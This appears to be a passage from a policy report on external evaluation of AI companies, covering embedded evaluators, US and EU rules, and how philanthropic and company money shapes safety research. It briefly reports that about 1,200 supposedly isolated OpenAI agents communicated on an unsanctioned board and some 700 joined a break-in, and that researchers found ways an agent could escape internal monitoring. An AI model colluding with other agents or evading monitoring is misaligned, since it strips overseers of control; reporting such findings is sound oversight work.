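Apollo describes two projects of a suitable size. In one, evaluators send the company a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them on intermediate versions of a model and returns the transcripts. In the other, evaluators study an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value. A doctoral student could do either without moving into the company's offices. The evaluators would still have to show the company their tests, and a developer that has seen a test can train its next model to pass it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy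 is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation therefore needs to protect both sides' secrets. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards that would let evaluators get deeper access remotely, which would suit universities better than on-site work. GovAI argues for embedding evaluators partly because a company can control security more tightly on its own premises.

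Universities may be better prepared than anyone to study whether staff at AI companies take alarms seriously or feel able to report bad news, because social scientists have long studied organisations from within. In the 1970s, for example, the French scholar Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute observing how its scientists worked. Most of the embedded teams named so far specialise in testing models instead.

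### Whether inside work replaces outside work

People who think embedding evaluators in AI companies will make university research less important can point to questions that only insiders can answer. An embedded team can look for deception in the records of a real training run, while a professor can only test a public model in an artificial setting. Policymakers who have evidence from inside a company will probably pay less attention to tests of its public models. Companies have already left most serious outside findings without a documented response.

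Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year, more than the main NSF call for computer science offers in total for multi-year awards. Even if only part of that money goes to salaries, it will attract people who might otherwise have joined a university group.

But embedding also creates a need for outside checks. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis in METR's November assessment, because readers lack most of the key evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Anyone with API credits can repeat a test of a public model. If METR reports that one of its methods detects misbehaviour in an unreleased model, a university group can test the method on an open model and measure how often it fails there.

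The number of embedded evaluators is also very small. Based on the January estimate of 15 to 20 staff, six people make up 30 to 40 per cent of Apollo. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect what the public learns about both companies. Goyal and colleagues contrast this small group, which has extensive access, with the much larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. The Forum's signatories want companies to treat embedding as a complement to wider access for researchers, and Transluce says its own embedded work cannot replace other kinds of oversight.

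OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They will not show whether ChatGPT gives teenagers bad advice or treats job applicants unequally, and outsiders remain well placed to study both. Embedded teams will probably displace university researchers mainly from studying whether a company's internal controls work, which professors could never examine properly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. In that case, the main independent evidence would come from research that needs no company's permission.

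### What the law requires of evaluators

US federal law does not require AI companies to admit outside evaluators, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of the leading companies. Other proposals would first decide who is qualified to do such audits. The VET AI Act, which two senators introduced in 2024, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary specifications for outside assessments and an advisory committee recommend qualifications for assessors. A university's chances of qualifying under such a law would depend on criteria that nobody has written yet.

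California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet this definition, so the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

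New York City has a stricter rule, but it covers only automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such a tool need an independent bias audit of it every year. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. A university researcher can meet these conditions, and the audit is mostly statistical comparison that needs little access to a model's internals.

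The EU's rules come closest to requiring independent evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar in safety to one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and a commitment to protect confidential information. The Code doesn't exclude any type of institution. A university group with a strong publication record would easily meet the expertise requirement but might struggle with information security.

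Another part of the Code suits universities better. After releasing a model, signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, and must not retaliate against those who test it in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. This protection is close to a safe harbor, though it applies only to research on systemic risks.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without needing the company's invitation, and can appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts must have relevant scientific or technical expertise and be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including its source code. A professor appointed this way would have legal authority behind the request, which no evaluator embedded at Anthropic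 or OpenAI has.

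## Philanthropic money and where it goes

A European Commission appointment would not pay for a professor's research group between assignments. Public grants used to cover most of that expense. As those grants have become scarcer in the United States, private giving for AI safety has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the 2026 total is on track to pass $1 billion, more than three times what NSF's main computer science call offers across all topics.

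### The main donors and how they choose

The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide by Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects. Some are estimates, and Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because the two cover different sets of funds.

| Donor | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How researchers get a grant |
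|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff usually find them; a few open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No way to apply |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | They apply, and outside recommenders judge |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | They answer calls with deadlines |

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff decide what the field lacks and look for someone to supply it. Hazell (2026) describes this work in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on its AI policy team. A grantmaker might pitch an idea to possible founders, ask an applicant for a larger budget, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Coefficient recently paused its open call for AI governance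 projects, partly to free staff for this kind of work. In September it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call aimed at people who want to found AI safety organisations, not at professors who want three years of support for two students. Funding can run from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, works much more like a public research agency. It concentrates on academic research and publishes calls with topics, amounts and deadlines. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, lists two of this year's calls. One offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour inside language models, and the other offered up to $5 million, or possibly more, for research on the risks of the most capable systems. Both closed in May. Schmidt Sciences was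 due to announce decisions in the summer, but Manifund had found no announced winners by 1 November. The programme's head left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, also for Moskovitz. Its recommenders rate how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant, and software turns their ratings into grants. For example, a recommender with $300,000 to allocate might value the first $100,000 for a university laboratory at 9 points and the second at 4, and successive sums of $100,000 for a nonprofit at 8, 6 and 3. The software would pick the three highest values, giving the laboratory $100,000 and the nonprofit $200,000. The donor rates the recommenders in a similar way, which determines how much money each one allocates. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, and Tallinn could adjust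 the final amounts, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. By November it had published no list of recipients, and Manifund could find only three named staff on the programme. The foundation may be the donor most interested in funding a researcher who wants to test ChatGPT's effect on teenagers, although its wealth depends on ChatGPT's success.

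These donors differ even more in the size of their largest grants. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit founded by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of UK AISI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The conditional part alone is more than Schmidt Sciences' AI safety giving for 2025 and 2026 combined. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

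### The share that reaches universities

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI safety giving that goes to universities, but donors' grant lists allow a rough estimate. We count a grant as university money if the recipient is a university, and multiply each donor's university share by its total for 2025.

For Coefficient, the sample is 25 grants it listed in 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Universities received about $11.4 million of the $27.9 million in stated amounts, or 41 per cent. One grant to the University of Texas at Austin has no stated amount. Oxford's $5.4 million for work on AI governance and MIT's $3.6 million for research on AI trends make up four-fifths of the universities' money, and neither award is mainly for testing models.

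That sample covers less than 7 per cent of Coefficient's giving for the year, and it leaves out Redwood's $36 million grant, which was larger than all 25 combined. Including it cuts the universities' share to 18 per cent.

SFF's list is complete enough to count directly. SFF recommended $582,000 for groups at Cornell, Oxford and Toronto, which is 1.7 per cent of its $34.3 million. Another $860,000 went to two groups linked to Oxford and Berkeley through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and purchases for university researchers. Including these grants raises the share to about 4 per cent. The estimate for Schmidt Sciences is slightly too high because it counts the whole sum as university money.

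| Donor | Universities' share in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 18 to 41% | $73 million to $167 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2 to 4% | About $1 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to 100% | Up to $10 million |
| All three | 18 to 39% | $83 million to $178 million |

The true share is probably nearer the bottom of this range, because the sample misses large grants to nonprofits, including Redwood's. It has probably fallen since, because Resolution and Redwood alone account for about $230 million of Coefficient's roughly $1 billion in 2026.

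Even so, universities may be getting more money than before. A tenth of $1 billion would be $100 million, more than the low estimate for all three donors in 2025 and enough for over 200 average-sized awards in NSF's main computer science call. This money could replace a good part of what NSF has stopped awarding in computer science, but only for researchers whose topics interest the donors. Project Tailwind, for instance, automatically filters out proposals that do not concern catastrophic AI risks.

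### Why the largest grants go to nonprofits

Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws leading mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution waited six weeks for its $160 million. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A nonprofit can start hiring within days of such a decision, without the administrative delays that held up the Future of Humanity Institute's grants at Oxford.

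Pay is also easier to settle outside a university. Resolution says it pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. A university that accepted such a budget would have to explain to its other faculty why one group's postdocs earned more than professors.

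The donor also gets the full-time work of Resolution's staff on one research programme, whereas a professor teaches, sits on committees and supervises students who have to write their own theses. The Resolution announcement contrasts the tight feedback loops of AI companies with research that proceeds "at academic speed". Low overhead also attracts donors to nonprofits. A nonprofit can put its office costs into the budget openly, while a university loses money when a donor pays little overhead.

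A less obvious reason is a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they handle $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. In December 2025 the University of Waterloo announced a Coefficient Giving grant of $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI agents (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). The money that went to Resolution would pay for about 390 grants of that size, and somebody would have to read, question and follow up each of them. Hazell says he regularly saw proposals turned down or delayed because nobody had time to assess them, though they were probably good enough to fund. This shortage naturally works against small academic grants, whatever donors think of universities.

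Universities offer donors good value. The Waterloo grant funds the work of two professors whose universities already pay their salaries, so almost all of it can go to students and experiments. It also helps train people whom nonprofits such as Resolution will want to hire. However, donors' support for doctoral students is irregular. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has paused its doctoral fellowship and is not taking applications this autumn.

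A university post also gives a researcher some protection if a grant falls through. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation for one independent researcher's grant because of public statements it found objectionable. A tenured professor in the same position would lose the project but keep their salary.

BERI's model suggests a compromise between hosting researchers at a university and hosting them at a nonprofit. The researchers stay at the university, and the nonprofit pays for what the university is slow to approve. But the university still has to tolerate the group, and Oxford's relations with the Future of Humanity Institute show that it may not.

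### How AI share prices reach a laboratory

Many of these donors made money from the companies whose risks they now pay others to study. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. The center, a Swiss nonprofit that has since renamed itself Macroscopic, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. Most of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models.

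Anthropic's employees and founders could soon matter more than any of these funders. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming each held 1.8 per cent. At the listing valuation, those pledges would be worth about $150 billion, less any dilution. One per cent of that would exceed Coefficient's AI safety budget for 2026.

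Much of the money may go elsewhere, to malaria nets or political campaigns, and nobody can force the donors to follow through. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares. Coefficient is preparing for the money anyway. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the donors spent 10 per cent of their assets annually.

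The value of those assets can fall quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic still went public two weeks after the worst day, but donors with shares in AI companies were poorer than they had been in October.

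A moderate fall in share prices can cause a severe fall in new grants. Suppose a donor holds $2 billion of AI shares, gives away 10 per cent of their value each year, and has already promised $120 million a year to current grantees.

| Fall in share price | Budget for the year | Already promised | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $150 million | $120 million | $30 million |
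| 40% | $120 million | $120 million | Nothing |

A 25 per cent fall removes more than 60 per cent of the new grants. For example, a professor's three doctoral students and postdoctoral researcher might cost $380,000 a year together. Of that, an NSF award pays $110,000, a two-year grant from this donor pays $206,000 (the Waterloo rate), and the department pays the remaining $64,000. If the donor's grant began in January 2026 and shares crashed that autumn, the group's income would not change at first, because the donor would honour its promise. At the end of 2027 the professor would apply for a renewal, which would count as a new grant. If the donor refused it, the group would lose 54 per cent of its income, enough to pay the postdoctoral researcher and one student.

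The department could not easily help, because university endowments also hold technology shares. A crash that emptied the donor's budget would reduce the income a wealthy university might lend as bridge money. An evaluation nonprofit with a single donor has even less protection once its grant runs out. Resolution says Coefficient is its only funder for now, and that it hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

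Donors can soften the effect by selling shares early or by basing each year's budget on an average of several years. Past grantees face less danger than those of the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Some FTX grantees had to worry about returning money they had already received. Transformer reports the view that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not carry that risk.

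Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its worth rises and falls with theirs. This is close to true of the specialised nonprofits, but universities and government institutes still have taxpayers' money, which depends instead on budgets and elections. Testing would still be needed after a crash, because hundreds of millions of people would go on using models that companies had already released, and those companies might have fewer staff to look after them.

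### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators' independence

Bak-Coleman argues that the nonprofits now presenting themselves as independent evaluators belong to the same network as the AI companies, because billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, held a fellowship at the Georgetown centre and directed the AI programme at the donor Longview Philanthropy.

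Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a foundation with oil money paid for the inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent just because the money came through a charity. He takes his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in an assessment. He expects defenders to reply that former company staff have sold their shares or changed their views. He considers individual actions and intentions irrelevant, because his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it.

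Some philanthropic funders of AI safety work have ties to Anthropic. SFF recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, mostly as a pledge to match other donations. The money came from Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and METR now examines Anthropic from inside. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its safety policy released in February 2026. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

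Some evaluators and donors have strict rules meant to limit conflicts of interest. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned donations down. The rule as stated does not mention outside investors such as Tallinn, but METR says its limits are much tighter in practice. The donor Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October that by default it donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it does not profit from companies its policy work affects. Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies, and in March Transformer found no published policy on donations from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI.

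The evaluators' published findings are better evidence of their independence than their rules are, because a captive evaluator would not have published them. METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face break-in, and that about 700 joined the attack. In an October 2026 review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", even though METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. The same month, researchers from METR and Redwood described several ways an agent could have escaped OpenAI's internal monitoring.

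They do not fully answer Bak-Coleman, because he is asking about trust, and a sceptical reader can always wonder what the evaluators left out. His argument is also stronger about which questions evaluators choose than about the answers they reach. Transformer points out that many evaluators share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and a rule about donations cannot change that. An evaluator may be honest about whether a model schemes and still give little thought to whether a company's chatbot overcharges customers or misleads patients. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of the money in SFF's 2025 round went to AI. The fund's stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, so someone with other worries about AI has to find another donor.

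### Whether the argument applies to universities

Universities take money from the same funders. Oxford's AI governance initiative received $5.4 million from Coefficient and a recommendation for $311,000 from SFF in 2025, and Ohio State researchers have won over $800,000 from Coefficient and nearly $600,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Staff ties to AI companies are no weaker at universities. Professors consult for these companies and take leave to work at them, and most of their doctoral students will look for jobs there.

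Income from other sources protects a university group from its donors. The professor in the example above gets 54 per cent of the group's money from one donor, while Resolution gets all of its money that way. The professor's salary comes from tuition or the state, so a donor who disliked a paper could shrink the group but not close it. The more a university group relies on AI wealth, therefore, the more Bak-Coleman's objection applies to it. Few outsiders could work out a group's reliance at present, but the group could publish the figures, as Transluce does when it reports what share of its revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

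This protection weakens as public money shrinks, even if the donors give no more. A group with $200,000 a year from NSF and $100,000 from a donor gets a third of its income from the donor. If its NSF money fell by 43 per cent, as new computer science awards did in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, the donor's share would rise to 47 per cent.

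## Research paid for by AI companies

AI companies also fund university research directly, though their programmes are small compared with the philanthropy that AI shares have made possible. NextGenAI, OpenAI's $50 million consortium, is worth about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But companies pay for some subjects that most large AI safety donors neglect, such as how chatbots affect teenagers, and NSF's near-halt in social science awards has left psychologists with few other places to apply. Many of these projects study the funder's own product.

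### Forms of company support

A gift is money that a company gives without buying anything in return. It may name a broad subject, but it has no right to reports, drafts or inventions. Under a sponsored research contract, the company and the university agree on a plan of work, and the company usually receives regular reports and an option to license what the researchers invent. The other forms of support fall between these two or combine them. Agreements vary, but these are typical terms:

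| Form | Who picks the topic | Who sees results first | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The professor, within a broad subject | The professor's group | The company, by not giving again |
| Sponsored research contract | The company and the professor together | The company, often a month or two before publication | Either side, with notice |
| Consortium | The university and the company, project by project | Depends on each project's agreement | The company, at renewal |
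| Pooled fund | The fund's manager | The researchers, then the manager | The manager for one grant, the donors for later rounds |
| Student fellowship | The student and supervisor, though the company picks the students | The student and supervisor | The company, usually after a year or two |
| Joint appointment | The professor and both employers | The company, for work done there | The company, for its share of the salary |

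American universities usually charge little or no overhead on gifts and their full rate on contracts. A university with a deficit therefore has a reason to prefer contracts, which give the company more control.

Gifts can still serve a company's purposes. In October 2026 OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation after a backlash among mathematicians, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

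A company that funds fellowships has little say over any one thesis, but it has some influence over which theses get written because it chooses among applicants. Fellowships also introduce students to a potential employer. Google, for example, pairs its doctoral fellows with mentors from its research staff.

Joint appointments create the closest tie. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September, worked part-time at both Google and the University of Toronto for a decade. When he left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He also said Google had acted responsibly. Nobody seems to have silenced him, but he had evidently felt constrained.

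### OpenAI's grants on mental health, teenagers and children

OpenAI has announced three research programmes on AI's effects on vulnerable users since December 2025, and their terms differ.

OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. It had received more than 1,000 applications by January 2026, and its own experts reviewed them, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000. If the average was $50,000, the money would have covered about 40 projects, or 4 per cent of the applications.

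In an opinion article on UC Riverside's website (2025), researchers in developmental psychology and AI accused OpenAI of "grantwashing". They noted that the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, and argued that good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for people at risk. That is a fair objection to OpenAI's grant programme as a source of clinical evidence. A $100,000 grant would still pay for a doctoral student to spend a year testing how chatbots reply to people who describe an eating disorder.

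The second programme is larger and has the fullest published terms. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers a total of $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, for research on people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI sets the priorities, and a panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the projects. Reviewers are to favour projects that can produce trustworthy findings whether or not these suit AI companies, but also projects that complement OpenAI's internal research. Studies of ChatGPT may get preference, which helps researchers who want to examine the product that most teenagers are likely to use.

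Grantees must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report later. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it. The call does not give OpenAI a veto over publication, but grantees may have to sign an agreement whose terms it does not specify. A researcher who hopes for another grant may report an awkward result to OpenAI and never get round to publishing it.

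OpenAI lets grantees spend at most 10 per cent of each grant on overhead. On a $1 million grant, that limit is $100,000, which leaves $900,000 for direct costs. At the 42 per cent effective rate that American universities averaged on federal medical grants, the same direct costs would bring in $378,000 for overhead, or $278,000 more.

The third programme gives researchers the most protection. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and committed $2 million to a scientific network that belongs to an international coalition on children's rights. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* promises that research teams will keep control of their conclusions and that the network will publish negative and inconclusive findings. Under the teenage programme, by contrast, an unwelcome result could stay in a report to the sponsor.

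Even if researchers control their conclusions, a funder may still influence which questions they study. OpenAI's contribution supports shared tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. These tools could help every later study, but they also determine what those studies measure. For example, a questionnaire about mood and hours of use would not show whether a chatbot encourages children to keep secrets from their parents.

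### NextGenAI and the AI Safety Fund

OpenAI launched NextGenAI in March 2025 with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, Howard University and the California State University system. It promised $50 million in research grants, computing money and access to its models, an average of about $3.3 million per institution. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) does not separate cash from credits or give terms for publication or for ending the support.

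Most of the NextGenAI projects it describes use AI rather than test it. Oxford is digitising rare texts, Texas A&M teaches AI literacy, and Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital want to shorten the time it takes to reach a diagnosis. Part of the Harvard project comes closest to safety research, as it aims to align AI with human values in medical decisions. The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* says that Michigan and OpenAI will run joint projects on applications that benefit society. None of this is improper, and a hospital may gain a great deal. But a group that wants to audit ChatGPT should not count NextGenAI as funding for its work, and its university now has a partnership with OpenAI to protect. California State is also a large OpenAI customer.

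The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, exists to pay for safety research and independent testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed, bringing the total to more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a neutral nonprofit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

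The AI Safety Fund's latest round gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations out of over 100 applicants, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). Four were universities: Caltech, Illinois, Toronto and Morgan State. The announcement came about a year after the calls for proposals. The average grant was about $455,000, close to the average for NSF's main computer science call. The calls covered biological risks, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and researchers could choose their own projects only within those subjects. The rest of the fund will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, so professors will have even less room to pursue their own questions.

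### Evidence from medicine

Medicine offers the best evidence on how sponsors affect research, because drug companies have paid for trials for decades and most trials name their funders. The standard analysis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 earlier papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

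Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results favouring the product (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (Medical Xpress, 2017). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions.

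Lundh and colleagues found that the usual measures of a trial's quality, such as random assignment of patients, did not explain the difference. Sponsors can get favorable results from sound trials by comparing a drug with a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Part of the difference may also have an innocent explanation, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail.

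A paper's conclusions can also diverge from its results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of cholesterol drugs. Studies without company money found larger effects, yet 18 of the 19 company-sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. The sample is too small to settle much, but it is a reason to check a sponsored paper's numbers before its summary.

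### Topics and findings in AI research

Company money can bias findings toward answers that suit the sponsor. It can also shift research toward questions that suit the sponsor, even when researchers answer them honestly. Suppose five laboratories study how a chatbot's design keeps teenagers talking, five study how parents supervise its use, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company's grants let the second five double their output, papers on design fall from half of the total to a third, though nobody has reported anything false. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes this as industrial selection, in which a company picks researchers whose interests already suit it and does not interfere with their work.

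Early studies of company funding for AI research mostly counted financial ties. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked up who had funded professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received support from large technology companies. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not measure whether the support affected the research.

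Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Among company-funded papers, 12 per cent reached a high citation mark, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding. The funding shares are minimums, because authors don't always acknowledge their funders, and the data end in 2022, just as the current boom began.

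In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They then searched all the papers for subjects that matter once people use a model, crediting each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

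| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Universities published 2.3 times as many papers as companies overall but six times as many on medicine and misinformation. Such subjects were a small share of both groups' work, though, at 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety, 16 per cent against 12, emphasising alignment and testing before release. Strauss and colleagues compared company staff with university staff, so their figures show what companies prefer to study but not whether professors who take company money shift towards the same subjects.

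Research on social media offers closer evidence on that point. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked the 1,210 people who wrote 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie meant that one of these companies had employed or funded them, or that they had written with its staff. The study found such ties in 49 per cent of the papers. They were unusually common in papers on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how platforms themselves work. Papers on mental health showed no clear difference.

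That pattern fits a shift in research topics from products to users, but it could have other causes. For example, companies may have had better data on sharing than on anything else. The definition of a tie is also so broad that a professor who had written one paper with a Microsoft employee would count as tied when writing about Twitter.

Evidence of biased findings is much scarcer in AI safety research, which seems to have no equivalent of the Cochrane review. Cochrane could compare thousands of trials because they all tested whether a treatment worked. AI evaluations with different funders seldom test the same model for the same thing, and a new model replaces the old one before anybody repeats the work. Universities could fill this gap cheaply by rerunning company-funded evaluations with public money and comparing the results.

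The closest evidence so far concerns choices of method. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, academics and Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Donald Trump. After they corrected for the number of effects tested, the p-value was 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. In an older study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers had counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that Meta's research applies a stricter standard to harms than to benefits. However, the stricter standard was good practice and different teams wrote the two papers, so the comparison does not prove that anyone chose a threshold to suit Meta.

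### The case for taking the money

AI companies have models, logs and users that nobody else has, so research done without the companies may be worse. This is true of questions about real use, such as how many people a chatbot harms. Even the critics accept this, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation between companies and universities. Company access matters less for alignment methods, which academics can study on open models. OpenAI has written that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research.

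Researchers can also get access to company data without taking company money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give data to approved researchers, though it remains unclear how well this works. Researchers with a legal right to data have less need to please the company that holds it.

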